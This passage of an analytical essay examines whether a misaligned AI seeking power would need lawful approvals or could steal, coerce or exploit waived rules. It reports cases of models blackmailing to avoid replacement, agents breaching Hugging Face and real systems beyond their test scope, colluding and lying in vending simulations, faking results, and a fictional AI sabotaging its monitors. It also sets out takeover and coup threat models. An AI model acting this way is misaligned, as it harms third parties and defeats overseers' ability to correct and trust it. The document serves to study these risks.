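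An AI that controlled a chip factory would still need a steady supply of materials, electricity and spare parts from companies in many countries. It could steal one shipment or threaten one supplier, but to keep the factory running for years it would have to do this repeatedly, and each delivery would give the supplier another chance to stall or call the police. Buying lawfully would avoid this problem because suppliers would want to keep the AI's business.

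Theft is least able to provide secure possession. A company can ask the police to remove a stranger who occupies its data centre, but an AI secretly using the same building can lose it whenever the owner replaces the machines, and has no legal recourse. The AI also cannot openly sell the servers or borrow against them, which is one of the disadvantages that tend to keep illegal firms small. Owners with legal title, meaning ownership that courts and police will protect, can plan years ahead for their property.

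But legal title is valuable only because somebody enforces it. An AI that could deter or disable the police and the army would not need a court to protect its data centre. The same would be true of Karnofsky's AI headquarters once governments hesitated to attack it.

North Korea is a partial example. The United States has publicly blamed it for the Bybit and Binance thefts, but American police cannot arrest hackers in Pyongyang, and few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over stolen cryptocurrency. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the thefts help to fund the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Stolen money has helped to pay for the weapons that make the thieves hard to punish, and an AI might try to use stolen money in the same way.

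The comparison with North Korea also has limits that favour the view that an AI would need legitimacy. North Korea had a territory, an army and millions of people long before it stole any cryptocurrency, so theft strengthened its protection but did not create it. Its weapons can deter attacks on what it already holds, but they do not make foreigners trade with it. Sanctions still restrict what it can buy, and it has to pay launderers to make stolen coins usable. An AI much stronger than North Korea might get around this by seizing its suppliers as well, or by building robots that could replace them.

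The harder problem for the AI is reaching that position. Until it can deter or disable enforcement, it has to rely on resources that humans can still freeze, switch off or take back. Stolen resources could be enough if deterrence required only information and a moderate number of servers. For example, the AI might be able to credibly threaten to shut down a country's power grid from computers scattered across many owners, a plan that would not require waiting for permits. If the AI first needed factories full of robots, it would have to capture them while humans could still fight back, or have people build them lawfully and wait for the approvals.

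## What do AI systems do now when a rule blocks their goal?

No current model is a superintelligence, but the behaviour of current models is the only direct evidence of what AI systems do when permitted methods fail. An AI can become better at breaking into networks while becoming less inclined to do so. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 became better at finding weaknesses in software and less likely to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. In *Instrumental Choices*, models seldom broke workplace rules, though they did so more often when researchers blocked the official procedure. In other tests, researchers have given models stronger incentives to break rules.

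### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the main test, in which the researchers told each model to serve American interests. The model then read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a system with different goals. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

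The researchers also tested the motives separately. In one version, the replacement had the same goals as the model. In another, nobody threatened the model, but it could leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goals.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
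| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 almost always leaked the documents but never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid being replaced, so a model's record with one kind of misconduct poorly predicts whether it will commit another. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak.

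Anthropic deliberately designed the scenario to leave few options other than blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The 96% therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail when it looked like the only way to succeed. It is weak evidence of how often the model would prefer blackmail to a workable appeal.

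The models could still have accepted being replaced. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed this option, along with a polite request to talk. It had seven minutes left and thought the request would probably fail and take too long. An AI that needed a permit could face the same problem on a larger scale if the lawful route was too slow to be useful.

Explicit rules helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced the rate of leaks from 96% to 75%.

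In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. The model's stated belief may not have been its actual reason for acting.

Anthropic has published the code for these experiments, so later models may recognise the scenario. This possibility would make a good result from a newer model hard to interpret. Accidents and tests built for another purpose avoid some of this difficulty.

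### Models that run shops

In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop badly. Andon Labs, the project's partner, also tests models in simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of this test, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and deals with late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit it.

Andon Labs also runs contests in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. In one of them, according to Futurism, Claude organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation.

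In a simulated vending competition in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about better offers elsewhere, made threats in business emails and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

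The broken agreements are less serious than they sound, because some of them fixed prices, which is illegal in the United States, and customers gain when a cartel member secretly charges less. The lies to suppliers and the missing refunds are more clearly dishonest because they took money from people who had dealt with the business in good faith.

It is also unclear whether cheating won the contest. Distill Intelligence reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in most of its runs and still performed below expectations. But in all these cases the model combined an ordinary business with misconduct, as the Prince Group did if the allegations are true.

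A simulated supplier cannot stop deliveries for good or sue the company behind the model, and the model may know that nobody is being hurt. For this reason, Andon Labs also has models run real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people can restock the machines for a fee. More recently, an agent called Mona has sold goods worth 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) and closed deals with other businesses. These businesses are so small that an agent has little to gain from a serious crime.

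### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. They found ways around both restrictions and set up a shared message board.

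METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, of which roughly 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked and thought private datasets on Hugging Face might help. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

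At first, some agents asked for access to private datasets. They sent these requests on 10 July, after one agent had found other people's login credentials exposed on the internet. A few got approval, and others got no reply. One agent chose a stolen account that looked well established for its request, a small example of using someone else's standing to make approval more likely.

Early the next morning an agent discovered a flaw that exposed private files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents soon began using it or looking for deeper access. They had waited less than a day for the approvals. Faster replies might not have prevented the attack, since the flaw gave access to much more than the agents had requested. But the episode contradicts the idea that an AI would wait for permission just because there was a procedure for granting it.

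The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only about a week after the breach.

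Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. It found no agent that tried to tell a human, and only a handful that considered it.

Agents did respond to permission from one another. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no right to approve anything, so perceived legitimacy can evidently influence AIs as well as people.

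The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and for stopping one another's plans. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs could respect rules among themselves while robbing outsiders, and this looks like a small example. But it is weak evidence for their broader claim because the agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, and AIs with conflicting goals might find cooperation much harder.

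### Did the agents want power?

METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
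| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials, which give control over computers. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. This fits instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to seek the same kinds of resources and power.

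But the agents sought the access to pass a test, and METR's list of motives does not include control over people. Some agents ended their own runs early to give the others information about the scorer. An AI that valued its own survival above all else would not do that, although one that cared about its group's success might.

The setting also affected how likely the models were to break into systems. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives customers. It later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about an escaped model, which would no longer be running inside the company's software.

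### When a model thinks the world is a test

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

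The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that its plan would be a genuine attack if carried out on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that the company it had broken into was real.

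Registration requirements slowed Mythos 5 but did not stop it. To publish malicious software on a public website, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It then found an email provider that did not require one. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

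Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" in these runs, and regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the runs where the model believed its instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, and reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

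In the British incident, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code. This is harder to explain as a mistake about internet access, because the AI Security Institute had deliberately provided that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended limits and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

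Similar incidents have occurred beyond these two companies. Meta has reported that its models also hacked real systems during testing, and METR had documented 44 cases by August 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

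### The response in Europe

On 2 August 2026, after the summer's break-ins, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against model developers. In September the Commission was also looking into an incident from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)).

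By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission was still studying the replies in early December, and Stanciuc reports that a decision to open formal proceedings could be delayed until January. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

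The investigation began five months after the break-in, too late to stop it, so Hugging Face and OpenAI had to do that themselves. The threat of a fine can still give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely, so the law may restrain an AI through its owner, as long as the owner still controls it.

The companies also reacted before any penalty. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

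### Newer models behave better, at least in tests

In November 2026 Anthropic published results, reported by Help Net Security, from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses, so its lower rate probably reflects less inclination to go outside the sandbox.

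Mythos 5.2 may also have noticed that it was in a test. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during a separate set of behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a suspicion of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

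Some of the improvement seems likely to be real, even if suspicion lowered the measured rate. As a rough calculation, if suspicion prevented all use of outside credentials and files in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the whole 3.1% would come from the other 57%. The rate there would be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below 39%. To hide an underlying rate of 39%, suspicion would have had to prevent the behaviour in about 92% of the scenarios. This is possible, because the 43% comes from different tests, but suspicion would need to have had a much stronger effect in the sandbox.

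AI models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail less when it said it was being tested, but Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a test. A developer that wants models to obey the law must therefore train them to behave well whatever they believe about their surroundings.

### Breaking a rule and planning a route to power

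All these models were trying to finish tasks that people had given them. They broke rules when the task seemed impossible, when a deadline was close or when they could gain by cheating, and they mostly improvised. The AI in the dispute over legal delay would have its own long-term aim, and would have to compare lawful and unlawful routes to that aim that might take years.

Researchers could test part of this comparison by giving a model a long project with a slow lawful route and a fast unlawful one, then varying the wait for approval and the chance of detection. If the model took the unlawful route mainly when the wait grew longer, slow approvals would be pushing it towards crime. If it responded mainly to the chance of detection, better monitoring could keep it on the lawful route even when approvals were slow.

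The result would be harder to trust for an AI that was planning to take control than for one that was only trying to complete the project, because an AI planning to take control would have a reason to choose the lawful route whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

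## Could an AI gain control lawfully, and would the delays be waived?

An AI that sought control lawfully might not have to wait long, because the people who set the waiting times can shorten them. Companies and governments want AI to do more of their work, and they may hand it power and suspend the rules that slow it down. The AI might then need to commit few or no crimes. Both sides of the dispute over legal delay usually treat officials instead as an obstacle that the AI must wait for or get around.

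### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed people to run them. A company, for example, needs workers, who then spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work instead, people may keep their votes, but they lose the influence that came from being needed.

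In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outcompete one that insists on human approval, so managers hand over decisions even if they would rather not. As wages shrink relative to the economy, companies have less reason to make what people want. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less say. In the severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and some can no longer afford necessities.

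The law may even speed up the replacement of workers with AI. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards, while few comparable rules apply to AI. The difference is smaller now that the EU enforces its AI Act, but a company still rarely needs a permit to replace a clerk with software.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023 and that did little harm. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character with little prompting. Culture matters here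 mainly because it affects what voters will accept. People who regard an AI as a close friend, for example, may oppose limits on it.

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. States that live on oil money, known as rentier states, depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, other governments might resemble rentier states. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

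Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would not solve the problem by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. This would give the state leverage over the people who live on its payments, while leaving them little economic leverage over it.

A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to serve them, but this argument is less convincing about whether the effects would be permanent. Habits, courts and constitutions could protect citizens for a long time. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

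All of this could happen without a scheme by the AIs. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and each step could be legal. The result might not be an AI takeover in the strict sense, since people could lose control without any particular AI or group of AIs gaining it.

If no AI is plotting, the influence that people lose is scattered among thousands of systems working for rival owners. A plotting AI could concentrate that influence by recommending suppliers that run copies of it, or by designing its successor to share its goals. It could also make the loss harder to reverse. If a government noticed that it could no longer overrule its software and asked for a plan to restore human control, an honest system would help, but a plotting one could supply a plan that was bound to fail.

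Plotting would help the AI much less at the beginning, when people were already handing over work. The AI could gain influence by being useful, and a scheme would only create evidence against it. To observers, it would look like the AI Barnett describes, which works for a living because it gains more from work than from revolt.

### The special economic zones in *AI 2027*

An AI takes this patient approach in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using a model despite signs that it is misaligned. The model secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve the model's interests. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders.

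The AI could plausibly stage a coup at that point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it lobbies instead. It gives better advice than any human lobbyist, trades favours and gradually gains more autonomy. It mostly follows the rules and breaks them only "when it's extremely sure it won't be caught", perhaps by blackmailing a stubborn official.

In this world, legal delays still hold up new medicines, but governments waive them for some factories. In 2028, new medicines arrive every week, and the American drug regulator processes them faster than ever but still "excruciatingly" slowly. Meanwhile, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones to speed up their military build-up. In these zones, AI plans production and "red tape is waived".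 By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

More zones follow around the world in 2029, partly because the early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030, the AI that has replaced both Agent-5 and its Chinese rival easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and a few months later it kills almost everyone.

The officials who waive the rules help the AI without knowing it. They think they are protecting their country from a rival, and each government fears being the slower one. This is the most believable part of the story, since governments often suspend ordinary procedures in wartime. Governments would probably be most tempted to waive the rules on construction, power supply and weapons, because a rival's faster factories are a much greater military threat than its faster drug approvals. Those waivers would also be the most useful ones to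 an AI that wanted physical power.

But the zones come too late to decide who wins. The scenario puts humans' last plausible chance to keep control at the end of 2027, and the zones appear in 2028. By then, the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work. The waivers speed up robot production after people have effectively lost control. They would matter more to an AI that needed robots before it could resist being switched off.

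The AIs in the story also act dishonestly, even though their takeover looks lawful. The earlier model lies about its research, and Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring. Human employees who did the same, or who misled the military about a foreign threat, could well face prosecution.

The AI Futures Project considers its story plausible even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, because lobbyists rarely persuade a government to suspend the rules for an entire industry. But few lobbyists can offer a booming economy and a promise of victory in an arms race.

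### Building first and getting the permit later

Governments can also remove a delay without changing any rule, by tolerating companies that do not wait. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry describe companies, such as Uber, that make changing the law part of their business plan. These companies start operating where the law is unclear or against them, and try to become so popular that politicians hesitate to ban them.

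Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, did something similar with the gas turbines that power its data centres in and around Memphis. Most of the dates below come from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent opponents of the project. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, also reports as many as 35 turbines in Memphis. The figure of 59 comes from Meyer (2026), in *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*.

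| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines arrive | From June 2024 | From August 2025 |
| xAI applies for a permit | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Regulator approves | July 2025, for 15 turbines | March 2026, for 41 turbines |
| Most turbines reported without a permit | 35 | 59 |

xAI had turbines on site in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit for any of them. It removed some after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue. The county approved the other 15 about two weeks later. The Southaven permit took 55 days from application to approval.

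xAI did not accept that it needed permits for the turbines it installed first. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that they were exempt, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026. The US Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to end the case, which the court refused to allow on 19 October, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice also represents the NAACP. On 30 October the judge ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the exemption and let the lawsuit continue, as reported by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

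The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would be about $45 million per turbine per year if the court counted one violation per turbine. The complaint lists 27 turbines that can generate at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. The Carnegie Endowment gives an illustrative cost of more than $500 million for a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $92 million per turbine. On these rough numbers, a company would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by waiting for the permit.

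The court could count several violations per turbine, which would change the result. It could also order xAI to switch the turbines off, as the NAACP asked in May 2026. That would hurt the company much more than a fine, but by the time of the NAACP's request, the turbines had already supplied it with electricity for months.

An AI acting through a company could copy this approach, so a permit requirement does not always cause a binding delay, even for a company that operates openly. xAI had unusually powerful friends, though, and a company without them might have had to stop sooner. Building first also attracts scrutiny that an AI relying on lawful cover would not want. Opponents photographed the Memphis turbines from the air, used thermal images to show which were running, and filled public hearings. But this scrutiny was about air pollution, and air regulators have little reason to ask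 what the computers are doing.

### Taking power through legal forms

Adolf Hitler first tried to take power by force, in Munich in November 1923. The police stopped the putsch within a day, and a court convicted him of treason. After about nine months in prison, he turned to elections, and in 1930 he testified in court that his party would come to power only by legal means. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 23 March, 52 days later, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

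Hitler's lawful route to power took about eight years from his release from prison, nearly all of it before he held office. Once he was chancellor, he could use emergency powers and a frightened parliament to change the rules in weeks. An AI might similarly need a long time to gain officials' trust, then face very little delay.

Hitler's route was also lawful mainly in form. Before the vote, the police had arrested many Communist members of parliament and driven others into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. The legal form probably still helped, because civil servants and army officers who might have resisted another putsch could tell themselves they were obeying a lawful government.

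The East India Company used force first and got legal approval afterwards. In October 1764, its army defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The following August, he granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly payment. He was in no position to refuse, but the company still thought the grant was worth paying for. It let the company use the existing tax system, with Indian officials still collecting the money, instead of building its own. Waiting for the grant did the company little harm because its army already dominated Bengal.

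Coup leaders often seek legal approval afterwards too. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds a 42% chance that a new constitution follows a successful coup. These leaders evidently valued a legal basis, but they did not need one to seize power.

### Why leaders in office succeed more often

A self-coup is an illegal power grab by a leader who is already in office. Writing in Asia Times, the researchers John Chin and Joe Wright report that about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, compared with more than four in five of the 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. For coups in general, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 472 successes and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. If we also count the 281 conspiracies in its data as failures, the rate falls to 41%.

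Most coup plotters are insiders too, so the comparison doesn't show that insiders do better than outsiders. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used dataset, define a coup as an attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus". A general who stages a coup already has soldiers who obey him. An AI with no official position would start with much less, so its chance of success would probably be below 50%.

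The figures also don't show that obeying the law is an advantage, since a self-coup is illegal by definition. A president who attempts one benefits from holding office. He can appoint allies in advance and give orders that look lawful to the recipients, so he has a good deal of perceived legitimacy even while breaking the law.

Some of the gap may come from differences in who makes an attempt. *Coups and regimes*, a working paper, argues that plotters assess their chances carefully before they act. Sitting leaders may be especially careful because they already have power to lose. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup. The counts also depend on definitions. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022 and finds large discrepancies between existing datasets.

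Chin and Wright leave out power grabs that follow constitutional procedure, such as the 2017 decision that let Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, stay beyond his term limit. These cases would be the most relevant to an AI that wanted to avoid crime altogether, but the success rates don't cover them. Powell and Thyne also count an attempt as successful after only seven days in power, whereas a takeover has to be irreversible.

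President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024 by declaring martial law. Soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly, but all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours. According to OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), Yoon failed partly because the military was reluctant to use force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek traces this reluctance in part to May 1980, when soldiers killed civilians during an uprising in the city of Gwangju. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party leaders defect.

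### Replacing the people who might refuse

AI could make such a defection impossible. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. A ruler who could replace them with loyal AI systems would no longer need to persuade them.

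Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state wants them to follow his orders, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which has priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. With no memory of Gwangju, they would hesitate only if trained to.

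The robots would not have to replace a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Partial automation might therefore be enough, although human soldiers in the remaining units could still fight back.

The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but it also covers AIs that only pretend to be loyal. A coup that relied on such systems might succeed for a time, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". An AI that got control this way would need no legal standing of its own, because the government would buy the robots and approve their use. If the government feared a rival, it might also shorten the purchasing process. The AI would have to behave well until people trusted it with weapons, which could take years, but permit requirements would have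 little effect on how long that took.

Forethought does not think this is inevitable. It expects many people to demand that military AI obey the law, and recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. These rules would also hinder a misaligned AI, unless the suppliers' systems all shared its goals or were willing to cooperate with it.

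### Would law-following AI prevent a takeover?

If AI systems replace officials who might have refused an illegal order, developers could train the systems to refuse instead. *Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes this for high-stakes uses, especially in government. An agent would serve the people it works for only within the law. The law would impose duties directly on the agent, requiring it to follow a broad range of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and his co-authors aim to keep the spread of AI agents from creating undue risks to life, liberty and the rule of law. They are particularly worried about "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever their masters find it useful.

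An AI that reliably obeyed the law would be unable to use many methods of taking over, though this might not prevent a takeover altogether. It would not steal cryptocurrency, break into Hugging Face or blackmail an executive, and it would have to wait for every permit unless somebody waived the requirement. In *AI 2027*, such an AI could not have committed the killings at the end, and it would probably have had trouble reaching a position of trust. If laws against fraud and false statements applied to AIs, a law-following Agent-5 could not have misled the military or sabotaged the systems that monitored it.

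But an AI can obey the law while accumulating money and influence, and legal rights for AIs would let it do so in its own name. It can also lobby to change the law. In a special economic zone that waives some rules, a law-following AI could do whatever those rules used to forbid. *Law-Following AI* sensibly treats the ability to track changes in the law as one of the skills such an agent needs. An AI with that skill could help write a new rule, wait for the legislature to pass it, and then act on it without breaking any law.

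Gradual disempowerment would be almost unaffected. It requires no fraud or violence, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions.

Law-following AI should be better at stopping a self-coup, because a self-coup is illegal. But the agents would have to decide quickly what the law was. South Korean presidents can declare martial law, and parliament can demand that they cancel it. A robot soldier outside the National Assembly would have had to judge whether Yoon's declaration was valid before any court had ruled on it. The Enabling Act would have been even harder to judge. An AI official that accepted parliament's vote would have carried out the decrees that followed, while one that took the arrests of members into account might have refused. If courts and ministries came to rely on AI for legal advice, AIs would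 also have a large say in how the law was interpreted.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the legal half of the proposal workable. Spain, for example, already lets certain bodies without legal personhood, such as investment funds, hold separate assets and answer for their own debts and fines. The technical half is more doubtful. A model might learn to look law-abiding in tests and behave differently when watched less closely, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that AI agents may not follow the law by default, but Hernandez Delgado thinks they give no technical reason to believe that obedience to law is easier to instil than good values.

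This problem affects every attempt to train an AI to have particular goals, so it is not a reason to prefer some other target. Hernandez Delgado's other criticism, which is more relevant to lawful takeovers, is that an AI trained on the letter of the law may look for the nearest action the wording permits, even if it defeats the purpose of the rule. Training the AI on the spirit of the law would require it to judge what each rule is for, which takes the kind of moral reasoning the proposal was supposed to avoid. A law that gave an AI permanent control of a country's factories could satisfy every formal requirement. To refuse to help pass it, the AI would have to believe that people should be able to change their minds later.

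Some constitutions include a version of that belief. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the experience of the Enabling Act, forbids any amendment abolishing the principle of democratic government. A rule like this would give a law-following AI a legal reason to refuse to help with a formal transfer of state power. It would not stop a government from taking an AI's advice on every decision, or a company from letting an AI run all its factories.

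## In which scenarios does legal delay bind?

An AI can avoid waiting for an approval by stealing what it wants, acting through a company that already has the approval, or getting a government to waive the rule. Legal delay lengthens its plan only if none of these works and the AI has time to wait. That gives a test with four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The plan needs something that an institution must grant, or something the AI could not hide if it took it.
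2. The AI cannot use anyone who already has that thing.
3. The AI cannot deter or disable the people who enforce the law.
4. No deadline forces the AI to act before the approval could arrive.

Only a few things, such as a court judgment, a patent or the command of an army, have to come from an institution, because they are worth something only while other people recognise them. Files and power stations are useful without that recognition, though of the two, an AI could secretly take only the files.

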